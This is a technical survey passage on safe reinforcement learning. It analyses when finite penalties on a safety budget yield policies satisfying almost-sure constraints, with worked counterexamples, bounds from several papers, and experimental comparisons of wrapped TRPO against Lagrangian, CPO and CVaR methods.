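A small example shows that an optimal policy may not exist otherwise. There is one state, the budget is zero, and the agent picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 at each step. The safety cost is $a$ and the task cost is $1+a$. If $n<1$, the agent does better by breaking the budget, because its cost per step is then $n$ instead of at least 1. Any positive $a$ breaks the budget, and a smaller $a$ gives a lower total cost, but $a=0$ doesn't break it, so no optimal policy exists. If $n\ge1$, choosing $a=0$ forever is optimal.

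Sootla and colleagues use task costs between 0 and 1 in their double-pendulum experiments. Their usual penalty of $n=200$ satisfies the condition, but $n=0$, which they also try, does not.

### Safety costs that jump

A3 is more restrictive than it looks, because it requires the safety cost $l$ to be continuous. Sootla and colleagues note that A3 holds if the transition is Gaussian with continuous mean and variance, but this covers only the original state $s$. The new budget $z'=(z-l(s,a))/\gamma_l$ is a deterministic function of $s$, $z$ and $a$. A3 requires that function to be continuous, which it is only if $l$ is.

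Many natural safety costs are discontinuous. If an agent incurs a cost of 1 in a dangerous region and 0 elsewhere, the cost jumps at the edge of the region, so A3 fails no matter how smoothly the agent moves.

Such a jump can make part (b) of Theorem 2 false. Suppose the agent chooses a number $a$ from 0 to 1 once and has a budget of zero. With probability $a$ it moves to a state that does one unit of damage at every step, and otherwise it is safe forever, except that choosing $a = 0$ does one unit of damage immediately. All task costs are zero. A1 and A2 hold, and the transition probabilities are continuous in $a$, so the only discontinuity is the jump in the safety cost at $a = 0$.

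Every setting of the dial carries a positive probability of damage, so $V_\infty=\infty$. In the penalised problem, a setting $a>0$ has cost $a\,n\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, which the agent can make arbitrarily small by reducing $a$. Hence $V_n=0$ for every $n$, and $V_n$ does not converge to $V_\infty$. The earlier example, in which the agent picks a whole number $k$ and fails with probability $1/k$, is similar, except that its ever safer choices have no limit, while here they converge to the unsafe setting $a=0$.

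If $l$ is lower semicontinuous, the safety budget used cannot jump up at the limit of a sequence of actions, so the remaining budget cannot jump down. With $n\ge c_{\max}$, more budget never increases the optimal cost, so the expected future cost is still lower semicontinuous, which is enough for the proof. We can therefore weaken A3 to weak continuity of the original transitions plus lower semicontinuity of $l$.

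For a dangerous region with a cost of 1 inside and 0 outside, the weaker condition holds if the edge counts as safe and fails if it counts as dangerous. A designer who wants the edge to count as dangerous can let the cost fall continuously from 1 to 0 over a short distance outside the region. The new cost is never lower than the old one, so any policy that satisfies the new constraint also satisfies the old one. However, the agent then uses up some of its budget when it is just outside the region.

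None of this arises in a finite MDP, because there are no nearby states or actions between which $l$ could jump, and $z'$ is continuous in $z$. All three assumptions therefore hold whenever $n\ge c_{\max}$.

### The Bellman equation in the limit

Sootla and colleagues prove part (b) with the 1992 theorem of Hernández-Lerma and Muñoz de Ozak on rising costs. They warn that, when the limiting cost is unbounded, one cannot generally claim that $V_\infty$ satisfies the Bellman equation without further assumptions.

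For non-negative costs this warning is unnecessary, because the optimal value always satisfies the Bellman equation, even where it is infinite. *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk, 2012) allows the cost of a single step to be plus infinity and treats this result as well known, citing a textbook by Bertsekas and Shreve. The result requires no continuity or compactness. A stationary policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, its action attains the infimum in the Bellman equation.

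The caution probably comes from the 1992 paper, whose theorem on the Bellman equation assumes that some policy has finite cost from every starting state. The augmented MDP violates this assumption because every state with $z<0$ has infinite cost.

Other properties do need assumptions. A minimising action might not exist, and $V_n$ might not converge to $V_\infty$, as with the dial.

The proof of part (b) has a gap of its own, because the 1992 theorem does not cover infinite limiting costs such as $\tilde c_\infty$. The tools from the earlier discussion of infinite costs close the gap. Take $n\ge c_{\max}$ and let $U$ be the limit of the rising values $V_n$. The action set is compact and the functions in the Bellman equation are lower semicontinuous, so we may exchange the limit and the minimum:

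$$U(s,z)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\min_a\big\{\tilde c_n+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_n(s',z')]\big\}=\min_a\big\{\tilde c_\infty+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(s',z')]\big\}.$$

So $U$ is a non-negative solution of the Bellman equation for the infinite-cost problem. The penalised costs are never higher than the costs in that problem, so $U \le V_\infty$. Since $V_\infty$ is the smallest non-negative solution, $U = V_\infty$, and part (b) holds even where $V_\infty$ is infinite.

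Feinberg and colleagues also mention a 1995 example of pathological behaviour in problems with lower semicontinuous costs and non-compact action sets. A2 rules out such problems.

### Converging values do not make a policy safe

Theorem 2 concerns the optimal values as $n$ grows, but an agent learns with one particular $n$, and the policy that is optimal for this $n$ may still violate the constraint. Sootla and colleagues expect the policy for a large $n$ to approximate the safe one well in many practical cases, but they allow for exceptions.

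The following exception satisfies all three assumptions. The budget is zero. At each step the agent picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 that measures how much risk it takes, and incurs a task cost of $1-a$. With probability $a^2$ it moves to a state where it incurs no task cost but one unit of damage at every step. Otherwise it faces the same choice again. The only safe policy is to choose $a=0$ forever, which gives a total discounted task cost of $V_\infty=1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 for $\gamma=0.9$.

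Reaching the damaging state costs $F=\gamma n/(1-\gamma)$ from that point on. In the Bellman equation, the terms that depend on $a$ are

$$-a+\gamma a^2(F-V_n),$$

and for large $n$ their minimum is at

$$a=\frac{1}{2\gamma(F-V_n)}>0.$$

Cutting corners slightly is always worthwhile, because the saving is proportional to $a$ while the risk is proportional to $a^2$. For $n=100$, we get $a\approx0.0006$ and $V_n\approx9.997$, close to the safe value of 10. But the agent takes the same small risk at every step, so it eventually violates the constraint with probability one, after about 2.6 million steps on average. Raising $n$ to 10,000 extends this to about 26 billion steps. For every finite $n$, the optimal policy is still certain to violate the constraint eventually, even though its value converges to that of the safe policy as $n$ grows.

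What a large penalty does limit is the risk over a fixed number of steps. From a feasible start, the optimal policy for $n$ costs at most $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and the penalties are part of that cost. Hence

$$\frac{n}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]\le\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathbb{P}(T\le k)\le\frac{c_{\max}}{n\,\gamma^{k}}.$$

With $c_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $n=1{,}000$, the probability of a violation within 100 steps is at most 0.27%. For 1,000 steps the bound is above 1, so it is useless. A bound of 0.27% over 1,000 steps would require $n$ to be about 8.5 million.

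## When a finite penalty gives the safe optimum (2021–2023)

In the last example, every finite penalty left some risk worth taking, because the agent could choose among infinitely many levels of risk. In a finite model it can't, and some finite penalty always gives the penalised problem the same optimal policies as the constrained one. But this penalty can be extremely large, and choosing it requires knowing the probabilities that an almost-sure constraint otherwise lets us ignore.

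### Every finite model has a threshold

Suppose the augmented MDP has finitely many states and actions, as it does when safety costs are whole numbers without discounting. Task costs lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$. After a violation the agent incurs $n$ at every step whatever it does, so we can merge all states with a negative budget into one. Let $T$ again be the first step at which the budget is negative, and define the discounted violation time of a policy $\pi$ from a state $x$ as

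$$R^\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge T}\gamma^t\Big]=\frac{\mathbb{E}^\pi[\gamma^T]}{1-\gamma}.$$

The penalised cost of $\pi$ is its expected task cost before the violation plus $n R^\pi(x)$.

There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies and finitely many feasible starting states. Among all pairs of a policy and a feasible start from which that policy is unsafe, there is therefore a smallest violation time $R_{\min}$, and it is positive. From a feasible start, some safe policy costs at most $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, while an unsafe one costs at least $nR_{\min}$. If

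$$n>\frac{c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)R_{\min}},$$

no unsafe deterministic stationary policy can be optimal. Randomisation and memory don't change this. An optimal policy of any kind takes only actions that attain the minimum in the Bellman equation, and each such action belongs to some optimal deterministic stationary policy, which is safe. Safe policies cost the same in both problems, so above the threshold the two problems have the same optimal policies and $V_n$ equals $V_\infty$ at every feasible state, rather than merely approaching it.

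To get an explicit number, let $K$ be the number of augmented states with a non-negative budget and $p_{\min}$ the smallest positive transition probability. If a deterministic stationary policy can violate the constraint at all, the shortest path to a violation visits no state twice, so it has at most $K$ steps. The agent follows this path with probability at least $p_{\min}^K$. Hence $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]\ge(p_{\min}\gamma)^K$, and a sufficient penalty is

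$$n>\frac{c_{\max}}{(p_{\min}\gamma)^{K}}.$$

This bound grows very fast. With 100 original states and a budget of 5, there are 600 augmented states. For $p_{\min}=0.5$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $c_{\max}=1$, the bound is about $10^{208}$. A budget of 9 raises it to about $10^{347}$, which is too large for double-precision arithmetic to represent.

A much smaller penalty is usually enough, but the required penalty can in fact grow exponentially. In the earlier example of the car with unreliable brakes, a driver at speed 1 and distance 10 who always brakes crashes with probability $10^{-22}$. If a stationary car could save one unit of cost by entering this state, the penalty would need to exceed $10^{21}$ to outweigh the saving.

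In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) use a finite penalty to decide when an aircraft should switch from an untrusted controller to a safe one. Their basic model is finite and deterministic. They modify the rewards so that the result is simple to test. If the optimal stationary policy has a non-negative total reward, it is safe and also optimal for the original rewards. For random transitions, they too need a lower bound on the probability of an unsafe path, and this bound is a power of the smallest transition probability.

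### A cheap action with a small risk

A model with one working state shows how the threshold depends on the risk. At each step the agent chooses between a safe action, which costs 1, and a risky action, which costs nothing but fails with probability $p$. After a failure every step costs $n$. The safe policy costs $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The cost $J$ of always taking the risky action satisfies

$$J=\gamma\Big[p\,\frac{n}{1-\gamma}+(1-p)J\Big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad J=\frac{\gamma p\,n}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-p))}.$$

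The safe policy is cheaper if

$$n>\frac{1-\gamma(1-p)}{\gamma p}=1+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma p}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$, the results are as follows.

| Failure probability $p$ | Exact threshold | General bound $c_{\max}/(p_{\min}\gamma)^K$ with $K=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.1 | 111 |
| 0.0001 | 1,112 | 11,111 |

The general bound is about ten times too high because it counts only a failure at the first step, whereas an agent that always takes the risky action faces the risk repeatedly.

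The policy changes abruptly at the threshold. With $p=0.01$, the agent never fails if $n=13$, but if $n=12$ it takes the risky action at every step and is certain to fail, after 100 steps on average. A designer who believes $p$ is 0.01 when it is really 0.005 will choose a penalty that has no effect on the agent's behaviour. The penalty of 200 that Sootla and colleagues usually use would be enough in this example only if the risk is at least 0.06% per step.

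Unlike trimming and the minimal budgets, a finite penalty therefore requires a lower bound on how likely the possible transitions are.

### What matters is how soon and how likely failure is

The number of states is a poor guide to the penalty. Call an action unsafe if it may lead from a feasible state to an infeasible one. Suppose that after any unsafe action, whatever the agent does next, a violation follows within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The unsafe action then costs at least $q\gamma^H n/(1-\gamma)$, so it cannot be optimal if

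$$n>\frac{c_{\max}}{q\,\gamma^{H}}.$$

An agent that never takes an unsafe action stays among the feasible states forever. The argument does not depend on the number of states, so it also works in infinite models if an optimal policy exists. For the car with reliable brakes, $q=1$ and $H=3$, since a driver who makes a mistake crashes within three steps. With $\gamma=0.9$, a penalty of $1.38\,c_{\max}$ is enough. With 11 possible distances and 4 speeds, the bound based on the number of states is $103\,c_{\max}$.

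A safety budget can make $H$ large by postponing the violation. Suppose an agent can open a valve but never close it. The open valve saves one unit of task cost per step but leaks 0.01 units of harm per step from the next step onwards. With a budget of 2, the budget becomes negative at step 202. The exact penalty threshold is $1/\gamma^{202}$, which is 7.6 for $\gamma=0.99$ and about 1.75 billion for $\gamma=0.9$. The second threshold is so large because an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ gives very little weight to costs 200 steps away.

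In the last section's final example, with a task cost of $1-a$ and a failure probability of $a^2$, the time to failure is short, but $q$ has no positive lower bound. If we allow only values of $a$ that are multiples of $1/m$, the model is finite and a threshold must exist. Comparing the safe action with the smallest risky one in the Bellman equation gives

$$n>\frac{(1-\gamma)\,m}{\gamma^2}+\frac1\gamma.$$

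For $\gamma=0.9$, this is 13.5 for $m=100$ and 1,236 for $m=10{,}000$. Finer grids need larger penalties, and no finite penalty is enough for the continuous problem.

Having infinitely many actions is not enough to cause this. If the failure probability were $a$ instead of $a^2$, the saving and the risk would shrink at the same rate, and any $n$ above $1/\gamma^2\approx1.23$ would make $a=0$ optimal. With $a^2$, the saving per unit of risk is $1/a$, which grows without limit as $a$ approaches 0. A positive $q$ rules this out, but the modified example shows that it is not necessary.

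### Safe value functions

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that a finite penalty is enough to give the safe optimum in a large class of deterministic control problems, in discrete or continuous time. The penalty $p$ applies once, when the system enters a failure state and the run ends. They call the set of feasible states the *viability kernel*. A *safe value function* is the optimal value function of a problem whose optimal controllers all avoid failure from every state in the kernel and are also optimal for the constrained problem.

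Besides deterministic dynamics, the theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that optimal controllers exist, and that a system outside the kernel always fails within some fixed time $T_f$. The proof compares values on the two sides of the kernel's boundary. Outside the kernel, the system must fail within $T_f$ steps, so its value includes a penalty of at least $p\gamma^{T_f}$ and falls without limit as $p$ grows. Inside it, a safe controller always guarantees some fixed value. Once leaving the kernel is worth less than staying in it, even after the immediate rewards are included, no optimal controller leaves. In discrete time this happens for every penalty above

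$$p^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma}-\inf V\right].$$

Here $R_U$ is the highest reward outside the kernel, $R_{\text{leave}}$ the highest reward for an action that doesn't lead into the kernel, $R_{\text{stay}}$ the lowest reward for an action that does, and $\inf V$ the lowest constrained value in the kernel. With task costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$ instead of rewards, $p^*$ is at most $c_{\max}/((1-\gamma)\gamma^{T_f+1})$. A single penalty $p$ is equivalent to a penalty of $n=(1-\gamma)p$ at every later step, so this is the earlier bound with $q=1$ and $H=T_f+1$, where the extra step is the one that leaves the kernel.

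Massiani and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a robot on a shelf. It loses reward at a rate of 1 until it reaches the far end, but gains reward at the same rate while falling off the near end. The agent's time horizon $\tau$ is the time after which the weight of a reward has fallen to $1/e$. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and $\tau=1$, the exact threshold is about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and about 295 if it takes five. A longer horizon gives more weight to the penalty at the end of the fall, which lowers the threshold, and to the losses on the shelf, which raises it. For the shorter fall, the threshold is about 59 at $\tau=0.2$, and it is slightly higher at $\tau=10$ than at $\tau=1$.

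The required penalty also depends on the task reward. In a simplified model of a satellite, with $\gamma=0.6$, the failure states are a crash and a loss of radio contact. If the satellite receives a reward only for reaching its equilibrium position at rest, any positive penalty is enough. If it receives a reward of 1 for being near this position at any velocity, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can also collect this reward on its way to failure. A reward function that punishes high speeds requires a penalty of 136. Designers should therefore avoid rewarding states from which failure is inevitable, and avoid punishing safe states.

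The assumption about the time to failure excludes many standard models. In continuous time it conflicts with Lipschitz dynamics, in which the rate of change cannot vary abruptly between nearby states. In such models, the time to failure typically grows without bound as the starting state approaches the boundary of the kernel. The satellite model has this problem, and its computed version meets the assumption only because it uses a finite grid of 401 by 301 states. The penalties of 111 and 136 were computed on that grid, and a finer grid may need larger ones. Massiani and colleagues argue that real systems do fail in bounded time. For example, a model of walking robots predicts falls that take infinitely many steps, but nobody observes such falls.

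Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to stochastic systems with the *invariance kernel*, the set of states in which the system can remain despite every disturbance, in place of the viability kernel, but they don't prove this. The example with failure probability $a^2$ shows that the extension needs another condition. Its infeasible state fails immediately, so the time to failure is bounded, but no finite penalty works. With random transitions, the probability of failure after an unsafe action matters as well as the time to failure. Massiani and colleagues also warn that if the invariance kernel is empty, so that no policy is safe, a penalty probably makes the controller perform worse on its task.

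### An explicit penalty from a planning horizon

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a similar bound and use it to set the penalty in a learning algorithm. Their starting point is that an agent often needs to look only a few steps ahead to avoid an accident. A driver, for example, has to look ahead only as far as the car's stopping distance. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one, and they assume that this takes at most $H^*$ steps. Transitions are deterministic, and after a violation the agent receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. With rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, their lemma states that every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one if

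$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

To translate this into costs, set $c=r_{\max}-r$, so that $c_{\max}=r_{\max}-r_{\min}$ and $n=C+r_{\max}$. The condition becomes $n>c_{\max}/\gamma^{H^*}$.

The exponent should be $H^*+1$, because the unsafe action takes one step before the $H^*$ steps from the irrecoverable state begin. Take $\gamma=0.9$ and an agent that can earn 0 forever or take an unsafe action that earns 1, followed by one more step that earns 1 and then a violation. Here $H^*=1$, so the printed condition is $C>0.11$. But with $C=0.15$, the unsafe action is worth $1+0.9-0.15\cdot8.1\approx0.69$, so the agent takes it. The correct threshold is 0.23. The error is small when $\gamma$ is close to 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H^*=10$, the correction raises the threshold from 0.106 to 0.117.

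Such a small penalty is enough because it recurs at every later step. With $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty of 0.117 per step adds up to 11.7.

Thomas and colleagues extend the guarantee to an agent with an imperfect model of its environment. For each state and action, the model gives a set of possible next states that must include the true one. The agent computes pessimistic values by assuming the worst next state in each set. If some action has a pessimistic value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe, given a large enough $C$. This condition is strict because even the worst-case return under the model must be at least as high as the return from receiving the lowest reward forever. Far from the data, the sets may be so large that no action meets the condition.

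The algorithm they test departs from this theory. It averages over several learned models instead of taking the worst case, because the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. It also plans 10 steps ahead and computes $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. The theorem provides a basis for the penalty but doesn't guarantee that the trained agent is safe.

Thomas and colleagues also outline an extension to random transitions, in which an action counts as safe if the agent can keep the probability of failure below $p$. An unsafe action must lead to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The resulting formula divides by $q\gamma^H-p$. But they note that $q\le p$, which makes this number negative, so the division reverses the inequality and the derivation yields an upper limit on $C$ instead of a lower one. The derivation is easy to repair for almost-sure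 safety, because a safe policy fails with probability zero. The terms with $p$ disappear, leaving the bound $n>c_{\max}/(q\gamma^H)$.

### Penalties without discounting

Discounting reduces the penalty for late violations. Without discounting, the penalty does not depend on when failure occurs, but the length of the run limits how much the agent can save by taking risks. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, studied finite problems in which the agent has to reach a goal but may get stuck in a state from which it cannot. They compared a finite penalty for getting stuck with an infinite one. If no policy can rule out getting stuck, the infinite penalty gives every policy infinite expected cost, so they defined the optimum for that penalty as a policy with the lowest expected cost among those that maximise the probability of reaching the goal. They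 showed that a sufficiently high finite penalty gives a policy that is optimal in this sense. The result covers infeasible starts, where discounting can make a certain but late violation preferable to an unlikely early one.

With a finite penalty $D$ for dead ends, a state from which the agent might still reach the goal can have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose the state's only action costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$ and leads to a dead end with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The expected cost from this state is $D+\varepsilon$. Raising $D$ doesn't help in this example, because the action's cost rises too. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and incur the penalty $D$ in any state where continuing would cost at least that much.

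An explicit penalty for undiscounted problems comes from Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*. In their model every run ends in either a safe or an unsafe final state, and a safe policy is one with the lowest possible probability of an unsafe ending. If rewards lie between $R_{\min}\le0$ and $R_{\max}\ge0$, a policy is safe whenever it is optimal for a penalty larger than both $-R_{\min}$ and

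$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}.$$

Here $D$ is the longest expected duration of a run from any state under any policy that is certain to end it. $C$ is the "controllability", which measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of a safe ending. An agent can gain at most $R_{\max}-R_{\min}$ per step, over at most $D$ steps, by being unsafe. The formula compares this gain with the smallest increase in risk, $C$.

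Their definition of $C$ takes the smallest difference in safety over all pairs of policies, so it is zero whenever two policies are equally safe, for example when there are two safe routes to the goal. The minimum should cover only pairs that differ in safety. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for all rewards within the range. This is too strong, because an agent whose task rewards are all zero will avoid the unsafe state for any positive penalty. The formula gives a sufficient penalty, which may be larger than a given task needs.

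In the four-state example, the controllability at the starting state is $|1-2p|$, where $p$ is the probability that an action has the opposite effect. At $p=0.49$ the actions hardly matter, and the factor $1/C$ is 50. Computing $C$ and $D$ would require evaluating every policy, so the learning algorithm uses the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated and leaves out $1/C$. This is justified in a deterministic environment where a safe goal is reachable, but in a stochastic environment the theorem does not apply to the penalty the agent uses.

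### Penalties on whole runs

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) also add the accumulated safety cost to the state, but for runs of fixed length $N$. A run with a total safety cost $L$ above the budget $d$ incurs a penalty of $\lambda L$. They divide the penalty at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ to cancel the discounting, so late violations are penalized no less than early ones. Dividing this way is practical only for fairly short runs, because with $\gamma=0.99$ the penalty at step 1,000 is about 23,000 times as large as at the start.

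Their theorem requires $\lambda=\infty$ for the almost-sure constraint, but they also bound the probability of a violation for finite $\lambda$. Let $G$ be the amount by which the almost-sure constraint lowers the best reward. Every violation incurs a penalty of at least $\lambda d$, and taking risks can gain at most $G$, so an optimal policy violates the constraint with probability at most $G/(\lambda d)$. With $G=10$ and $d=5$, setting $\lambda=200$ limits this probability to 1%.

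In a finite model, this bound also gives an exact penalty, which Jiang and colleagues do not point out. Some optimal policy is deterministic, and from a fixed starting state each of its possible runs has a probability of at least $p_{\min}^N$. If the probability of a violation is below $p_{\min}^N$, it must therefore be zero. A sufficient penalty is

$$\lambda>\frac{G}{d\,p_{\min}^{N}},$$

which is about 2.1 million in the same example if $N=20$ and $p_{\min}=0.5$. The exponential growth is the same as before, with the length of the run in place of the number of states.

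Jiang and colleagues also show that if the penalty is the same for every violating run, each finite $\lambda$ solves a chance-constrained problem exactly. The permitted probability of violation cannot be set directly, but depends on $\lambda$ and goes to zero as $\lambda$ grows. Their algorithm instead starts with a high $\lambda$ and reduces it by 5%, down to a fixed minimum, whenever the highest cost in a batch of recent runs is below the budget. This makes the policy less conservative, but a rare violation that does not occur in the batch does not affect $\lambda$.

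A later paper, *The Weakest Link* (2026), uses a penalty of $-n$ in training language models. It proves that the penalised reward falls as $n$ grows and that an optimal policy with finite value in the limiting problem is safe, but it does not give a finite $n$ large enough to guarantee a safe optimum.

### The penalty as a Lagrange multiplier

The standard theory of constrained optimisation seems to answer the question. The almost-sure constraint is equivalent to a limit on an average, $R^\pi\le0$, as it was with a safety budget of zero. The penalised cost, task cost plus $nR^\pi$, is then the Lagrangian of this problem, with multiplier $n$. If the problem has a finite optimal multiplier, any finite $n$ above it gives an exact penalty.

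The usual guarantee that such a multiplier exists is Slater's condition, which requires a policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare. Suppose the constraint were $g(\pi)\le0$ and some policy $\pi_0$ had $g(\pi_0)=-s$ with $s>0$. Write $J$ for the task cost and $J^*$ for its constrained optimum. An optimal multiplier $\lambda$ satisfies $J^*\le J(\pi_0)-\lambda s$, so

$$\lambda\le\frac{J(\pi_0)-J^*}{s}.$$

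The bound gets weaker as the slack shrinks and doesn't exist when the slack is zero. No policy can have a negative violation time, so a constraint that requires zero violation time never has slack, and Slater's condition always fails.

This doesn't mean that there is no finite multiplier. Let $v(\varepsilon)$ be the lowest task cost achievable when we allow a discounted violation time of $\varepsilon$. A penalty $n$ makes the safe policy optimal exactly if

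$$v(0)-v(\varepsilon)\le n\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\varepsilon>0,$$

which means that no violation saves more than $n$ per unit. In a finite MDP, the constrained problem is a linear programme over the discounted frequencies of states and actions, a formulation that *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes. Linear programmes have finite optimal multipliers whenever they have an optimal solution, with or without slack. This gives a second proof that finite models have a threshold. In the example with $p=0.01$, the risky policy saves 10 units of cost and has a discounted violation time of 0.826, and $10/0.826$ is the threshold of 12.1.

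In the example with failure probability $a^2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a small $a$ at every step saves about $10a$ and causes a violation time of about $81a^2$. An allowance of $\varepsilon$ therefore saves about $1.1\sqrt\varepsilon$, or $1.1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ per unit of violation. This ratio is about 1,100 for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and about 110,000 for $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$. It grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so there is no finite multiplier.

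The shape of the penalty also matters. According to *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024), which deals with average constraints, the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one once the penalty weight exceeds the largest optimal multiplier. *CSPO* (2026) adds that a finite weight can give this exact match only for certain penalties with a kink at the limit, under further conditions, while smooth penalties such as a square typically need an infinite weight. Suppose we replace $nR$ with $\rho R^2$ in the example with $p=0.01$. An agent that flips a coin at the start and follows the risky policy with probability $\varepsilon$ saves $10\varepsilon$ and incurs a penalty of $0.68\rho\varepsilon^2$. For $\rho$ above 7.3, the best $\varepsilon$ is about $7.3/\rho$, which stays positive however large $\rho$ is.

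One could restore Slater's condition by allowing a small violation $\eta>0$, since every safe policy would then have slack $\eta$. But Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty works less well for this relaxed problem. In their example, which their calculation treats as a single choice, the agent chooses the probability of a risky action, and the best probability within the permitted risk is 0.1. The agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all probabilities are equally good, so a learning algorithm may return any of them, including unsafe ones. When the permitted risk is zero, every penalty above 10 gives the right policy, so the exact multiplier isn't needed.

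These results concern exact optima, which many learning algorithms don't aim for. Soft actor-critic, on which Thomas and colleagues build, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring. If an unsafe action is worth $\Delta$ less than the only safe alternative, the resulting policy still takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta/\alpha})$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. A larger penalty reduces this probability but never makes it zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) therefore gives a weaker guarantee for such agents, that for any tolerance $\delta>0$, a sufficiently large penalty makes the optimal policy "$\delta$-safe".

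## What state augmentation achieves in experiments (2022 onwards)

A learning algorithm designed to find the exact optimum finds only an approximation when it uses a neural network. A small error when little of the budget remains is enough to break an almost-sure constraint, so we can't tell from the theory alone how safe the trained agent will be.

Sootla and colleagues applied their wrapper to five standard algorithms. PPO and TRPO limit how much each update may change the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from stored data. MBPO and PETS learn a model of the environment, which MBPO uses to generate training data and PETS uses to plan. The algorithms need no changes, because the wrapper adds the remaining budget to their input and applies the penalty.

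### Two pendulums

In the first two tasks, the agent has to swing up a single pendulum or balance a double one. The safety cost depends on the angle $\theta$ between the (first) pole and the upright position, in degrees:

$$l=1-\frac{|\theta-25|}{50}\quad\text{if }-25\le\theta\le 75,\qquad l=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

An upright pole therefore incurs a cost of 0.5 per step, so the task conflicts with the constraint. In the double-pendulum task, a run has at most 200 steps and the agent earns a reward of about 1 per step for balancing. A cost budget of 40 allows 80 upright steps, so a good safe agent should earn roughly 80, or slightly more if it leans the first pole to the side with lower cost.

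Sootla and colleagues trained each method with 5 random seeds and tested each resulting policy in 100 runs (25 for PETS). They compared the wrapped algorithms with two kinds of method for average constraints. Lagrangian methods add the safety cost to the task cost with a weight that rises while the average is over the budget. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) builds the limit on the average into every policy update. The plots show individual outlying runs, which matter more than the mean for an almost-sure constraint.

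On the single pendulum, with a budget of 30 and 300 training epochs, the wrapped versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within the budget in every test run. The Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded it in some runs. Wrapped SAC performed best overall, while wrapped TRPO lost the least performance compared with its Lagrangian version. The wrapped model-based algorithms also stayed within the budget but lost some task performance.

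The double pendulum shows that an average can mislead even when transitions are deterministic. CPO and Lagrangian TRPO met the limit on average, but they favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Some of their runs resembled those of an unconstrained agent. Wrapped TRPO had the best overall results. A search over settings for Lagrangian TRPO found little improvement over the defaults.

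### A robot arm and two mobile robots

The other tasks are Reacher, in which a robot arm must avoid an unsafe region, and a navigation task based on Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for constrained learning. In the navigation task, a "point" or "car" robot starts at a random position and drives to a goal with an unsafe region nearby. It incurs a safety cost for each step it spends in that region.

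These experiments add a CVaR constraint, which limits the average safety cost of the worst 1% of runs. They also add a Lagrangian method in which a PID controller, a standard feedback rule from engineering, adjusts the weight. The table gives the mean and 99th percentile of the safety cost per run, calculated from training data rather than separate test runs.

| Method | Reacher, budget 10 | Point robot, budget 20 | Car robot |
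|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without constraint | 18.15 / 19.36 | 16.18 / 55.08 | 19.88 / 68.02 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.44 / 14.85 | 19.21 / 55.05 | 16.65 / 64.07 |
| Lagrangian with PID controller | 5.68 / 10.94 | 18.24 / 59.78 | 13.72 / 83.00 |
| CPO | 9.95 / 13.18 | 17.92 / 58.04 | 16.75 / 73.00 |
| CVaR constraint | 7.81 / 17.41 | 0.93 / 33.02 | 1.02 / 39.00 |
| Wrapped TRPO | 4.51 / 9.12 | 0.19 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.00 |

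Wrapped TRPO has the lowest safety cost in every column. Its return is only about 4% lower than unconstrained TRPO's for the point robot and 5% lower for the car, well within the spread between runs.

The comparison with the average-constraint methods is less informative for the mobile robots. Sootla and colleagues set the budget to roughly the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so an agent that ignores safety already meets the average constraint, and Lagrangian TRPO and CPO have almost nothing to correct. The results for these two methods show how much harm an average constraint permits, but not that the methods failed to meet it. The CVaR method did violate its constraint for the point robot, because 1% of its runs cost at least 33 and the worst 1% therefore averaged more than the limit of 20.

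Some wrapped TRPO runs had a safety cost, since the means are above zero. The 99th percentiles are zero, so at most 1% of runs had one. For the car, the mean over all runs was 0.22, so the runs with a safety cost averaged at least 22. Assuming that the car's budget was also 20, some of them exceeded it.

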